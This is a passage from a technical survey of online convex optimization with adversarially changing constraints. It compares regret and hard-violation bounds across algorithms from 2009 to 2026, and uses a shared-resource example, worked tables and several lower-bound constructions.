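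Neely and Yu got the violation down to √T a few months later by assuming strict feasibility, meaning that some action s obeys every rule by a margin of at least η. They keep a running total of the constraint values that never drops below zero, which they call a virtual queue, and use it as the weight on the latest rule. When the queue is long, it pulls the learner towards s more strongly than the losses can pull it away. The queue therefore levels off at a length proportional to √T/η.

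The drawback is that the violation bound contains a term in 1/η², so a margin ten times smaller can make the bound up to a hundred times larger. Yu, Neely and Wei (2017), in *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints*, describe these as the first conditions known to allow sublinear regret and violation under arbitrarily changing rules, but Sun and colleagues had already achieved both with common feasibility alone, though with more violation.

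The margin also doesn't help with hard violation. Once negative values count as zero, no action has a positive margin, and Yuan and Lamperski could not find a way to extend the √T result to this case. In *Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2022) bounded hard violation under changing rules without assuming a margin, but only by order T^(3/4). Their algorithm keeps a minimum penalty on violations, however well it has complied so far, and has to solve an optimisation problem every round. They left open whether any algorithm could get below T^(3/4) without a margin while keeping regret at √T. Liakopoulos and colleagues had earlier attributed the gap to the margin assumption.

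### Why the 2009 construction no longer works

Nature's strategy in the two-by-two game relies on a benchmark that can make up for a breach later. An always-feasible benchmark must satisfy every rule, so an action that breaks one is permanently excluded, and the set of possible benchmarks can only shrink as rules are revealed.

In the convex version of the game, x is the weight on row 1, and column 2 imposes the rule 2x − 1 ≤ 0. Once Nature plays column 2, the benchmark set permanently excludes every action above 1/2. A learner that plays 1/2 from then on breaks no rule and has no further regret.

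The proofs use this property in weighted sums of the constraint values. If u is always-feasible, every g_t(u) is at most 0, so any sum with non-negative weights is also at most 0. For an average-feasible action, this is guaranteed only when the weights are equal. In the 200-round example, row 1 has a constraint value of +1 for 100 rounds and −1 for the next 100. With weights of 2 in the first half and 1 in the second, the sum is +100. All the algorithms above weight the rules by past violation, so their weights vary from round to round.

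The new benchmark is much easier to match. Over those 200 rounds it earns 50, compared with 200 for row 1 in hindsight and 100 for the cautious learner that stayed within the limit throughout. Once column 2 has appeared, the benchmark's average reward in this game is always half of the convex hull that Mannor and colleagues proved attainable. In return, the learner can get guarantees on both hard and terminal violation.

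### One inequality for regret and violation

Sinha and Vaze settled the question Guo and colleagues left open. Their algorithm has regret of order √T and hard violation of order √T log T, without a margin. It needs only one gradient step and one projection onto the known action set per round.

Let D be the diameter of the action set and G the greatest steepness of any loss or rule. The learner divides all losses and breaches by 2GD. Write F_t for the scaled loss and b_t(x) for the scaled breach, which is zero if x obeys the rule. The running violation is

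Q(t) = b_1(x_1) + … + b_t(x_t).

The algorithm measures how serious this total is with an exponential *potential*, Φ(Q) = exp(λQ) − 1, where λ = 1/(2√T). The slope of the potential, Φ′(Q) = λ exp(λQ), gives the weight on the rule. After seeing the round's loss and rule, the learner forms a *surrogate loss*

h_t(x) = F_t(x) + Φ′(Q(t)) b_t(x)

and takes a gradient step on it. The step size comes from AdaGrad, a version of gradient descent that takes smaller steps the larger its past gradients have been.

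The proof compares the learner with any always-feasible action u.

1. Because Φ is convex, it rises in round t by at most Φ′(Q(t)) b_t(x_t), which is the penalty part of the learner's surrogate loss.
2. The action u breaks no rule, so its surrogate loss is just F_t(u). The rise in the potential plus the loss gap F_t(x_t) − F_t(u) is therefore at most h_t(x_t) − h_t(u).
3. Summing over rounds shows that Φ(Q(t)) plus the regret on the scaled losses is at most the regret on the surrogate losses.
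4. AdaGrad keeps the surrogate regret below √2·D times the square root of the sum of the squared gradients. After scaling, the gradient in round τ is at most (1 + Φ′(Q(τ)))/(2D). Since Q never falls, the last weight is the largest, and the surrogate regret is at most √t + Φ′(Q(t))√t.

Together these steps give

Φ(Q(t)) + regret_t ≤ √t + Φ′(Q(t))√t.

The choice of λ makes Φ′(Q(t))√t at most half of exp(λQ(t)), so the inequality becomes

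regret_t + ½ exp(λQ(t)) ≤ √t + 1.

Both bounds follow from this line. The exponential is positive, so dropping it leaves regret_t ≤ √t + 1. For the violation, the scaled losses of two actions differ by at most 1/2, so the regret can't be lower than −t/2. The exponential is then at most 2(1 + 2T), and taking logarithms bounds Q(T). Undoing the scaling gives

regret after t rounds ≤ 2GD(√t + 1),

hard violation after T rounds ≤ 4GD · ln(2(1 + 2T)) · √T.

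The exponential potential matters because regret can be very negative. A learner that violates the constraints may beat the benchmark by an amount proportional to T, and the inequality allows more violation when this gain is larger. With an exponential potential, a gain of order T allows a violation of only √T log T. With the potential Q², the losses need a weight of about √T to keep regret at √T, so a gain of order T allows Q² to reach order T^(3/2), which gives the T^(3/4) violation bound of the earlier papers.

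For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at some minimum rate everywhere, the potential Q² is enough to reduce regret to order log T, with hard violation of order √(T log T). Sinha and Vaze prove a lower bound of order √T for both regret and hard violation in problems with at least as many dimensions as rounds. Balasundaram and colleagues have since achieved violation below order √T.

### What the guarantee is worth

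With G = D = 1, the bounds are as follows.

| Rounds | Regret bound | Hard violation bound | Violation per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65 | 1,050 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 202 | 4,240 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,002 | 60,800 | 0.06 |
| 100,000,000 | 20,002 | 792,000 | 0.008 |

With these values, no action can breach a rule by more than 1, because some always-feasible action is at most a distance of 1 away. Even the worst possible learner therefore satisfies the bound for 1,000 rounds. For 10,000 rounds, the bound is a little under half of the worst case. It guarantees an average breach of 0.01 only after about 60 million rounds. The bound of Guo and colleagues is weaker still, at least 8,250 for 10,000 rounds and 260,000 for a million.

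The guarantee is also weakest early on. In a run of a million rounds, the bound allows the largest possible breach in each of the first 46,000. The guarantee would suit a system that is expected to run for a very long time and where each unit of overrun does little harm, but it would be nearly useless where large early breaches are unacceptable.

Total violation can reach a large fraction of such a bound even on an easy problem. Consider the shared resource again, with a loss of −x, a horizon of 10,000 rounds and a limit that is always 0.5. The weight on the rule starts at λ = 0.005, compared with 1 on the loss, so the agent moves almost at once to a share of 1. It stays there until the weight on the rule reaches 1, which happens when the total violation is about 2,120. At 0.5 per round, this takes around 4,240 rounds. The violation is then half of the bound, although the agent could have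 obeyed the rule by choosing the first limit reported to it. Its regret is about −2,120, so the regret guarantee holds easily.

This is largely due to the value of λ that the theorem prescribes, which one would tune in practice. Sinha and Vaze tuned it in a test on credit card fraud, using 284,807 transactions of which 492 were fraudulent. A small neural network had to classify each transaction before seeing the true label. Its loss was the prediction error on legitimate transactions, and its constraint value was the error on fraudulent ones. Varying λ traced out the trade-off between catching fraud and raising false alarms, and the area under the resulting curve was about 0.92, where 1 is perfect. In one plotted run the violation grew sublinearly, as the theory predicts, although the theorem doesn't cover this test because the network's losses aren't convex.

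### Forecasts of the next rule

Lekeufack and Jordan's guarantees depend on how well the learner forecasts the gradients of the next loss and the next breach. The error in each round is the squared distance between the forecast gradient and the true gradient at the learner's action. If E_f and E_g are the total errors for losses and breaches, regret is of order √E_f and hard violation is of order √E_g · log T.

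In the resource example, the gradient of the breach is 1 for shares above the limit and 0 for shares below it. The error in a round is therefore 1 if the agent misjudges whether its share will exceed the limit, and 0 otherwise. (The theorem also requires forecast gradients to vary smoothly, so the agent would have to round off the step at the limit.) An agent that misjudges 100 rounds out of 10,000 has E_g = 100, so √E_g is 10, while √T is 100. If the agent is wrong every time, E_g is T and the bound has the same order as Sinha and Vaze's, so bad forecasts can't make the rate worse than theirs.

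The algorithm is almost the same as before. At the end of each round, the learner forecasts the next surrogate loss and uses the forecast to help choose its next action. Sinha and Vaze weight each rule by a running total of its violations that includes the current round's breach, but a learner choosing its action for the next round doesn't yet know what that round's breach will be. Lekeufack and Jordan therefore use the total up to the previous round. This delay adds a term to the inequality, made up of each breach multiplied by the increase in weight it causes.

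If rules drift slowly, the learner can use the last rule as its forecast of the next one and get the better bound without any outside information. An operator who announces likely changes would help in the same way, even if some announcements were wrong. Anderson and colleagues had earlier studied perfect forecasts of the losses, which reduce regret to a constant but leave violation at √T.

### When the operator contradicts itself

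The main objection to all of these results is that they assume common feasibility. The adversary may choose the losses and rules to make the problem as hard as possible, but it must leave at least one action that never breaks a rule. Sinha and Vaze compare this with *realizability* in learning theory, the assumption that some available hypothesis fits the data perfectly. Real operators do contradict themselves, because different people write the rules or because circumstances change.

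Suppose the operator tosses a coin each round and then either caps the agent's share at 0.4 or requires at least 0.6. Whatever share the agent takes, hard violation grows by at least 0.1 per round on average. Once both rules have appeared, the regret bound is meaningless because no action satisfies both, which leaves nothing to compare with. The proof fails at its second step, which requires the benchmark's breach to be zero. If that breach is positive, the algorithm multiplies it by a weight that keeps growing.

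The benchmark can be too weak even when common feasibility holds. Suppose the limit is 0.5 in 9,999 rounds and 0 in one round. The only share that is feasible in every round is 0, so an agent that never takes anything has zero regret, although a share of 0.5 would have collected 5,000 with one breach. Permanently shrinking the benchmark set defeats Nature's strategy from 2009, but it also means that one unusual rule can lower the standard for the whole run.

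If the rules are random draws from a fixed distribution, the learner can be held to a higher benchmark. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* calls the always-feasible benchmark "rather restrictive" and replaces it, for this case, with an action that obeys the rule in expectation. If each limit is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, the benchmark share rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The paper's algorithm achieves expected regret of order √T and expected signed violation of order √T log T, without requiring a margin. Nature can't use the 2009 strategy here, because it can't time its rules to exploit the learner's past actions. But the learner loses the guarantee on hard violation, and the result doesn't extend to an operator who reacts to the agent.

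For adversarial rules, Sinha and Vaze drop the losses and study only how small the learner can keep its budget violation, the largest total overspend over any run of consecutive rounds. One of their motivating cases is a single model that must perform several tasks at once, with each task as a constraint. If the tasks have nothing in common, there may be no setting of the model that satisfies them all.

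Their algorithm keeps a separate running total for each rule, never letting it fall below zero, and takes gradient steps on the rules weighted by these totals. The budget violation is exactly the largest value any total reaches. Each rule needs its own total because the highest value among the rules can be positive in every round even if each rule's value averages to zero.

They replace common feasibility with one of two weaker conditions. The first requires some fixed action to meet the rules on average over every stretch of S rounds. Suppose the agent needs a share of at least 0.3 to run at all, and the limit alternates between 0.2 and 0.6. No usable share meets the lower limit, but a share of 0.4 is 0.2 above the lower limit and 0.2 below the higher one, so it meets the limits on average over every two rounds, and S = 2. Under this condition, the budget violation is at most of order √(ST),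 or of order S if that is larger. In the example, no algorithm could prevent hard violation from growing by at least 0.1 every second round. The learner doesn't need to know S, whereas Liakopoulos and colleagues had assumed that it did. If S is as large as T, the condition requires only average feasibility over the whole run, and the bound is of order T, which guarantees nothing.

The second approach does not assume that any action is feasible. Let P be the smallest budget violation that any fixed action would have had, in units of the largest possible constraint value. The learner's budget violation is at most of order P^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T. Over T = 10,000 rounds with P = 10, the first term is 1,000, so the learner's violation can be a hundred times that of the best fixed action and still satisfy the bound. With the coin-tossing operator, every share has an expected constraint value of 0.1,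 so P and the bound both grow in proportion to T. No learner could avoid a violation that grows this fast, since its own expected constraint value is also 0.1 in every round.

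## How much violation is unavoidable, 2024–2026

The 2024 bound of order √T log T limits the violation of one algorithm, but it doesn't show that every learner must violate the rules that much. Some violation is unavoidable, because no learner facing adversarial rules can have sublinear regret and also obey the rule in every round (Ghosh, 2026, *Constrained Online Convex Optimization*). In the shared-resource example, however, the unavoidable amount is small and doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

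Suppose the operator reports each limit exactly, and the agent starts with a share of 1 and from then on takes the lowest limit reported so far. Write m_t for the lowest limit after t rounds, with m_0 = 1. In round t the agent takes m_{t−1}. If the new limit is lower than that, the agent breaches it by m_{t−1} − m_t. If not, there is no breach and the lowest limit stays where it was. The hard violation is therefore

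(m_0 − m_1) + (m_1 − m_2) + … + (m_{T−1} − m_T) = 1 − m_T,

because the terms in between cancel. This is at most 1, whether the run lasts ten rounds or ten million. With the four limits used earlier (0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5), the agent takes 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. It breaches by 0.4 and then by 0.2, and the total of 0.6 is exactly 1 − 0.4. Its regret is never positive, because it never takes less than m_T, the largest always-feasible share.

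The argument also works when losses change direction and rules can set a minimum share as well as a maximum. The shares that satisfy every rule so far then form an interval. A learner that begins each round inside this interval can breach a limit by b only if the new rule cuts at least b off the interval. The interval starts with length 1, so the total violation can't exceed 1.

### Small breaches can still be frequent

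Suppose the limit falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 over T = 10,000 rounds, by 1/(2T) = 0.00005 per round. The agent always takes the previous round's limit, so it commits a breach of 0.00005 in each round, for a total of 0.5. A single drop from 1 to 0.5 in the first round would produce the same total with one breach.

The two are equally bad if the harm is proportional to the overrun, but the first is 10,000 times worse if each breach shuts down a machine or breaks a contract.

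In this example, the agent can limit its breaches by keeping a margin. Suppose it always stays 0.01 below the lowest limit so far, or takes nothing if that limit is under 0.01. A new limit then causes a breach only if it is more than 0.01 below the previous minimum, which can happen fewer than 100 times in a run of any length. The agent never breaches the steadily falling limit. It gives up at most 0.01 of reward per round, or 100 over 10,000 rounds. In general, a margin of 1/√T keeps both the number of breaches and the regret below about √T, whereas the agent without a margin had no positive regret but could breach in every round.

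### A lower bound for every algorithm

In one dimension, each violation uses up part of a short interval, but in many dimensions an adversary can keep finding directions the learner knows nothing about. Sinha and Vaze use such an adversary to prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm.

In this construction, an action has d coordinates, each between 0 and 1/√d, so the action set has diameter 1. Only coordinate t matters in round t. After the learner acts, the adversary tosses a coin to decide whether that coordinate must be at most 1/(4√d) or at least 3/(4√d). The loss is the coordinate's distance from the selected threshold.

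The two thresholds are 1/(2√d) apart, so wherever the learner sets the coordinate, the two possible violations add up to at least 1/(2√d). The expected violation is therefore at least 1/(4√d) per round, and the expected hard violation over d rounds is at least √d/4. Sinha and Vaze state a weaker bound of √d/8. By the same calculation, the learner's expected loss is at least √d/4. Because the adversary restricts each coordinate only once, some action matches every threshold exactly. That action violates no constraint and has zero loss, so the learner's expected regret is also at least √d/4.

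The construction works because what the learner finds out about one coordinate doesn't help with the next. But with d dimensions, the adversary runs out of new coordinates after d rounds. With 100 dimensions, the bound is 2.5 no matter how long the run continues. The bound reaches order √T only if there are at least as many dimensions as rounds. For example, it is 25 with 10,000 rounds and 10,000 dimensions. This can happen in deep learning, which Sinha and Vaze have in mind, where the action can be a list of model weights that is longer than the run.

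An adversary can also combine this construction with the standard one for ordinary regret by using half of the coordinates for each. Balasundaram and colleagues conclude that for every algorithm there is a sequence on which its regret is of order √T and its violation of order √d.

When a learner only has to satisfy the constraints and can ignore its losses, the unavoidable violation is close to √d. Sinha and Vaze show that such a learner can keep its hard violation to order √(d log d) over any number of rounds T. In each round, it plays the Steiner point, a kind of centre, of the region allowed by the constraints revealed so far. So if violation must grow with T when the dimension d is fixed, it must be because the learner also has to keep its losses low.

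### Shrinking feasible sets

Let S_t denote the set of actions that satisfy every rule revealed up to round t. Each new rule can only remove actions, so each set lies inside the one before. If the learner knew the final set in advance, it could run ordinary gradient descent inside it and never breach a rule. All of its violation comes from having to use the larger sets it has seen so far.

The algorithm from 2024 ignores these sets and reacts only to the latest rule and the total violation. Vaze and Sinha (2025), in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*, use them directly. After round t, the learner

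1. takes a gradient step on the loss f_t, of size D/(G√t),
2. moves to the nearest point of S_{t−1}, and
3. moves from there to the nearest point of S_t, which is its next action.

As before, D is the diameter and G is the steepness limit. The regret is of order √T for the same reason as in ordinary gradient descent. An always-feasible action belongs to every S_t, so neither projection can move the learner further from it.

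The learner starts round t inside S_{t−1}, and if p_t is its distance from S_t, it violates the constraint by at most G·p_t. An adversary can make this an equality by choosing G times the distance from S_t as the constraint function. Summed over all rounds, the hard violation is at most G(p_1 + … + p_T), which leaves the geometric question of how large this sum can be.

If a rule never changes, an agent can avoid violating it again after first seeing it. When the limit on the resource is always 0.5, an agent that starts at 1 needs to breach it only once, by 0.5. On the same problem, the 2024 algorithm accumulates a violation of about 2,120 over 10,000 rounds. Vaze and Sinha also found a one-dimensional sequence on which that algorithm's violation is of order √T log T, so a better proof could not give it a lower-order bound. The new algorithm's violation on that sequence is constant, but it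 must remember every past rule and project onto the region where they all hold, which may take much more computing.

Under the paper's own assumptions, the step-then-project algorithm is a counterexample to a lower bound as stated in *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper states that if the rule changes K times, an adversary can force any algorithm into hard violation of order √(KT). It measures regret against the always-feasible benchmark, assumes a strict-feasibility margin and lets the learner see the whole rule after each round. In this setting, step-then-project can breach only in a round that brings a new rule. There are at most K + 1 such rounds, including the first, and no breach exceeds GD. With a single change, the violation is therefore at most 2GD, while √(KT) grows without limit as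 the number of rounds T increases.

When a new rule can arrive in every round, how much violation is unavoidable depends on the shapes of the sets. Vaze and Sinha prove that the total violation stays constant if the sets are all balls or all boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Boxes are easy because each coordinate behaves like the shared resource. For other shapes, their bound is a quantity V that depends on the dimension, the diameter, the shapes and the distances between consecutive sets. They had no general limit on V, so their learner switches to the 2024 algorithm if V grows too large, and the worst-case guarantee remained at √T log T.

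### March 2026: two dimensions

In March 2026, Balasundaram and colleagues used a better analysis of an existing algorithm, step-then-project, to show that its hard violation in two dimensions is at most 4GD·T^(1/3). According to them, most theorists had believed that in two or more dimensions, an algorithm with regret of order √T must have violation of order √T in the worst case. The new bound refutes this for two dimensions.

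The proof tracks how a breach shrinks the permitted region. Suppose a new rule forces the learner to move a distance p to reach the nearest permitted point. The new region then lies entirely on the far side of the line through that point at right angles to the move. Let w be the length of the part of this line that lay inside the old region. The triangle with this segment as its base and the learner's old position as its tip belonged entirely to the old region, and the new rule has removed it.

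The region loses at least pw/2 of its area, which is a lot if the base is wide. If the base is narrow, the triangle's area is small, but removing it shortens the region's perimeter by at least √(p² + w²/4) − w/2, which is nearly p when w is tiny. So no cut can leave both the area and the perimeter almost unchanged. Balasundaram and colleagues multiply the area by 2/D, so that both quantities are lengths, and find that the larger of the two reductions is always at least p^(3/2)/√(2D).

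The region starts with a perimeter of at most πD and an area of at most πD²/4, so the reductions can't add up to more than πD + πD/2. It follows that

p_1^(3/2) + … + p_T^(3/2) ≤ (3π/√2)·D^(3/2), or about 6.7·D^(3/2).

Under this restriction, the sum of the distances is largest, at about 3.5·D·T^(1/3), when all T distances are equal. Vaze and Sinha's earlier analysis used only the region's average width, which in two dimensions is the perimeter divided by π. That measure alone was not enough because a wide, shallow cut hardly changes the perimeter.

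With G = D = 1, the two guarantees compare as follows.

| Rounds | 2024 algorithm, any dimension | Step-then-project, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 4,240 | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 60,800 | 400 |
| 100,000,000 | 792,000 | 1,860 |

The new bound guarantees an average breach below 0.01 after about 8,000 rounds, while the old one takes about 60 million, which makes it mostly irrelevant in practice. The new bound is useful in practice, but it covers only problems with two adjustable quantities.

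Balasundaram and colleagues suspected that the T^(1/3) bound was still too high, because their proof treats each round separately and doesn't account for how the learner gets from one cut to the next. They conjectured that in two dimensions the algorithm's violation stays constant. They could not improve on √T in three or more dimensions, because the obvious substitutes for area and perimeter, such as volume and surface area, give worse bounds.

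### May and July 2026: higher dimensions and a counterexample

In May, Sarkar and Sinha bounded the violation of the same kind of algorithm in every dimension. Sarkar and Chakrabartty (2026), in *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets*, report that their proof gives order √T for both regret and hard violation, and order log T for both when the losses are strongly convex. The √T result removes the logarithm from the 2024 violation bound, and the improvement in violation is much larger for strongly convex losses. In 2024, Sinha and Vaze had a violation bound of order √(T log T) for such losses, and reached order log T only when the learner's regret was not negative, for instance because the loss was the same in every round.

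Sarkar and Sinha's proof uses *self-contracted curves*, paths that never move away from any point they will visit later. Successive projections onto shrinking sets trace such a path, because every later point belongs to the current set and a projection can't increase the distance to it. A self-contracted path inside a bounded region has a limited length, however many steps it takes. Gradient steps can break this property, but their total length is of order √T, or log T with the shorter steps used for strongly convex losses, matching the two rates.

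The rates hold in any fixed dimension d, but their constants grow quickly with d. Sarkar and Chakrabartty put this dependence at order d^(d/2), which is 100,000 for ten dimensions. The 2024 bound doesn't depend on the dimension, so it is likely to be the stronger guarantee for problems of even moderate dimension over any realistic number of rounds.

In July, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) disproved their March conjecture in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*. They constructed losses and rules on which the violation of step-then-project is at least of order T^((d−1)/(2d)). In two dimensions this is T^(1/4), so the violation grows with T.

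In the two-dimensional version, the permitted region starts as a disc with the learner on its edge. The adversary repeats three steps:

1. It announces a rule that shaves a thin slice off the disc, exactly where the learner stands. The learner breaches the rule by the depth of the slice and moves inwards by that amount.
2. It chooses losses that draw the learner along to a nearby spot on the edge that it hasn't yet cut.
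3. It shaves off a slice there. When it has used all the chosen spots on one circle, it carries on with the next, slightly smaller one.

The slices have a depth of order 1/√T, so about √T circles fit between the full radius and half of it. A slice this thin is still about T^(−1/4) wide, so each circle has room for about T^(1/4) slices. The adversary therefore cuts about T^(3/4) slices in all, and multiplying by the depth gives a total violation of order T^(1/4). In a run of 100 million rounds, ignoring constant factors, this means 10,000 circles with 100 slices each, or a million violations of about 0.0001 each. The permitted region never shrinks below half its original radius, so lack of room doesn't cause the violations.

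In two dimensions, this algorithm's worst-case violation therefore lies between order T^(1/4) and order T^(1/3). The gap seems to come from the time the learner spends travelling between slices. Neighbouring slices are about T^(−1/4) apart and the learner's steps late in the run are about T^(−1/2) long, so it needs about T^(1/4) rounds to get from one to the next, and it violates no constraint on the way. If the adversary could move the learner instantly, it could cut a slice in every round. There is room for about p^(−3/2) slices of depth p, so T slices would each be about T^(−2/3) deep, for a total violation of about T^(1/3), which is the rate proved in March. A proof that improves on T^(1/3) would probably have to account for travelling time.

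The exponent in the July bound rises with the dimension, from 1/4 in two dimensions to 1/3 in three and 0.45 in ten, and approaches 1/2. Sarkar and Sinha's √T rate is therefore close to the best anyone can prove for this algorithm in high dimensions.

### Playing one round late

Sarkar and Chakrabartty get the same rates as Sarkar and Sinha with a much milder dependence on the dimension. After each round t, their learner chooses a point z_t that satisfies every constraint revealed so far and plays it in round t+1.

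If a learner follows a chaser one round late, its violation in round t is at most G times the distance between z_{t−1} and z_t, and so is the extra loss from playing z_{t−1} instead of z_t. If the points z_0, z_1, …, z_T form a path of length P, then the hard violation is at most GP, and the delay adds at most GP to the regret. For example, the path of the agent that takes the lowest limit so far runs from 1 down to m_T, so its length is 1 − m_T.

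The learner therefore needs a short path through the shrinking sets that also keeps its losses low. Methods for nested convex body chasing can supply the short path. The best of them travels at most ρ times as far as a traveller who knew all the sets in advance, where ρ is of order √(d log(1+d)). But a chaser pays no attention to losses, so Sarkar and Chakrabartty add a test. The chaser proposes a point after each round, and the learner accepts it if the total loss of its path stays at or below a reference value. This value is the lowest that any permitted fixed action achieves for

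total loss so far + (λ/2)·(squared distance from the starting point).

If the proposal fails the test, the learner jumps to the action that achieves this lowest value and starts a new chaser from there.

The squared distance keeps the jumps in check. Suppose the learner jumps to an action that is a distance δ from its last restart. At the time of that restart, the new action was worse than the best one by at least λδ²/2. For the test to fail, the chaser's proposals must since have lost more than this in comparison with the new action. But all of them lay within ρδ of it, so they can have lost at most Gρδ per round. The learner must therefore have gone at least λδ/(2Gρ) rounds without a jump. Over T rounds, the jumps can't add up to more than 2GρT/λ, and including the chaser's own movement,

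P ≤ ρD + 2Gρ²T/λ, and regret ≤ λD²/2 + GP.

Choosing λ of order √T makes both regret and violation of order √T, with no logarithmic factor in T. The dependence on the dimension d falls to √(d log(1+d)), which for ten dimensions is about 5 instead of 100,000, ignoring constants. Strongly convex losses serve the same purpose as the squared distance, and with them both regret and violation are of order log T.

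The main drawback is the computation, since the learner has to solve a constrained minimisation problem exactly in every round and also run a chaser. Sarkar and Chakrabartty leave open whether a method that uses only gradients and projections could depend as mildly on the dimension.

### Less violation for more regret

Allowing more regret can reduce constraint violation. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) gives a range of rates set by a parameter β. Over T rounds, regret is of order √T + T^β and hard violation is of order T^(1−β), ignoring logarithmic and dimension-dependent factors. At β = 1/2, both are about √T. With 10,000 rounds, raising β from 1/2 to 3/4 increases regret from about 100 to about 1,000 and reduces violation from about 100 to about 10.

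Sinha and Vaze start with a simpler problem, in which the learner divides its weight among N options, called experts, and both losses and rules are linear. For the general problem, they cover the action set with a grid and treat each grid point as an expert. Balasundaram and colleagues estimate that this requires order T^d computation per round, which is impractical in more than a few dimensions. If the functions are smooth, meaning that their gradients change gradually, a method that uses only gradients achieves similar rates with less computation.

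Sarkar and Chakrabartty's inequalities give the same trade-off without a grid. If λ is of order T^β, with β between 1/2 and 1, regret is of order T^β and violation is of order T^(1−β) plus a constant. A larger λ makes the learner move more slowly, so it breaks new rules less often but has higher regret.

In two dimensions, this trade-off is a poor way to reduce violation moderately. Lowering violation to T^(1/3) requires accepting regret of order T^(2/3), whereas step-then-project achieves the same violation with regret of order √T. The trade-off is useful in three or more dimensions, or when violation must be lower than T^(1/3). At the extreme, β = 1, violation stays nearly constant, but regret may grow in proportion to T, so there is no guarantee of performance.

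### If the rule comes before the action

Sarkar and Chakrabartty also study a learner that sees the current set S_t before it acts and must choose a point inside it, so it never breaches a rule. They assume that the learner also knows the objective, which stays the same throughout, and compare its choices with the best point in the final set. Choosing the best point of the current set in every round would already keep the regret at or below zero. The remaining problem is to limit how much the learner moves, which matters where, for instance, each change of action means reconfiguring equipment.

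For a strongly convex objective, the algorithm moves a total distance of order √(log T), and its regret is never positive. This dependence on T is provably optimal, since even in two dimensions, any algorithm with expected regret of at most order T^β, for some fixed β below 1, must move a distance of at least order √(log T) on some sequence of sets.

In the proof of the lower bound, the best permitted point alternates between left and right as new rules arrive. The adversary adds the next rule only once the learner is close to the current best point. If the learner stays farther away, the adversary leaves the permitted set unchanged until the end of the run, and the learner keeps incurring extra loss. Each wait may need to be several times longer than all the previous ones combined, so only about log T changes fit into the run. Each change forces the learner to move about 1/√(log T), so the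 total movement is about √(log T).

If the objective rises at least in proportion to the distance from the best permitted points, the total movement doesn't depend on T.

These rates grow far more slowly than those for a learner that acts first. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million multiplies √(log T) by 1.4, T^(1/4) by 5.6 and √T by 32. But seeing the constraint before acting accounts for only part of the difference, because the learner in this model also has a single known objective, while the learner that acts first faces a new and unknown loss in every round. The lower bound on movement also doesn't imply a lower bound on violation, because a violation can be at most G times the distance between consecutive points of the delayed path, but it can be much smaller, or zero.

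### What binds one algorithm and what binds all

The table gives the worst-case hard violation in terms of T for algorithms with regret of order √T. Every entry assumes common feasibility and exact reports.

| Dimensions | Lower bound for every algorithm | Lower bound for step-then-project | Best upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | constant | constant |
| 2 | constant | T^(1/4) | T^(1/3) |
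| 3 | constant | T^(1/3) | √T |
| 10 | constant | T^0.45 | √T |
| T or more | √T | √T | √T log T |

The first and last rows are settled, apart from a logarithm in the last. In the rows between them, the constant in the second column is of order √d, far below the upper bound. None of these papers rules out an algorithm that, in two, three or ten dimensions, has regret of order √T and a violation that stays within a fixed amount however long it runs.

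The July construction doesn't close this gap, because it depends on knowing how step-then-project moves. The adversary chooses the losses so that this algorithm arrives at each spot just before the cut. An algorithm that responded differently to the same losses might be well inside the disc, where the cut would miss it. To force violations from every algorithm, an adversary would have to make staying away from the edge increase the learner's loss, as the lower bound on movement does by leaving the set unchanged until the learner approaches. It would also have to do this often enough for the violations to add up, while keeping some action feasible throughout.

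## Accepting a share of the reward or a set rate of violations

One unusually strict round lowers the always-feasible benchmark for the whole run. The average-feasible benchmark avoids this, but no learner can match it in every setting. Some theorists keep the average-feasible benchmark but ask the learner for only a fixed share of its reward, limit how much the rules may change, or require the benchmark to make up for its breaches quickly. Others drop the reward comparison and control only how often the learner breaks the rules.

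### A share of the benchmark's reward

Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, scale rewards from 0 to 1 and constraint values from −1 to 1. They assume that some action, or random mix of actions, has a constraint value of at most −ρ in every round, where ρ is the strict-feasibility margin. Their learner is guaranteed at least ρ/(1+ρ) of the average-feasible benchmark's reward (a share called the *competitive ratio*), minus a term of order √T. Its terminal violation is also of order √T, ignoring logarithms.

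The share comes from mixing the benchmark with the safe action. Suppose a player chooses the safe action with probability 1/(1+ρ) and the benchmark with probability ρ/(1+ρ). In any round, the safe action contributes at most −ρ/(1+ρ) to the expected constraint value, and the benchmark contributes at most +ρ/(1+ρ) because its own value can't exceed 1. The sum is at most 0, so the mix satisfies the constraint in expectation in every round. Since no reward is negative, the mix also earns at least ρ/(1+ρ) of the benchmark's reward. A learner can match a mix that is feasible in every round, so it can earn this share too.

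| Margin ρ | Weight on the safe action | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% |

The argument does not depend on the benchmark obeying the rules on average, so the same share holds against the best fixed action chosen without regard to the rules.

If losses and rules are convex and the learner sees them in full after acting, the bounds against always-feasible actions imply this result. Sinha and Vaze's 2024 learner earns the same share, with hard violation of order √T log T, and doesn't need to know ρ. But Castiglioni and colleagues' method also works without convexity, and when the learner sees only the outcome of its chosen action. If the rules are random draws from a fixed distribution, their method earns the benchmark's full reward, minus a term of order √T.

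The formula can be very pessimistic. With the four limits used earlier (0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5), taking nothing has a margin of 0.4, so the guaranteed share is 0.4/1.4, or 29%. The average-feasible benchmark takes 0.55 per round, so the guarantee is only 0.16 per round, even though taking 0.4 every round never breaks a limit. The guarantee is this low because the formula allows for a benchmark that overshoots a limit by 1, while 0.55 overshoots by at most 0.15.

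Unlike regret, a competitive ratio also depends on where the reward scale starts. If every action earns at least half of the maximum reward, a guarantee of one third is worthless, because even the worst learner meets it.

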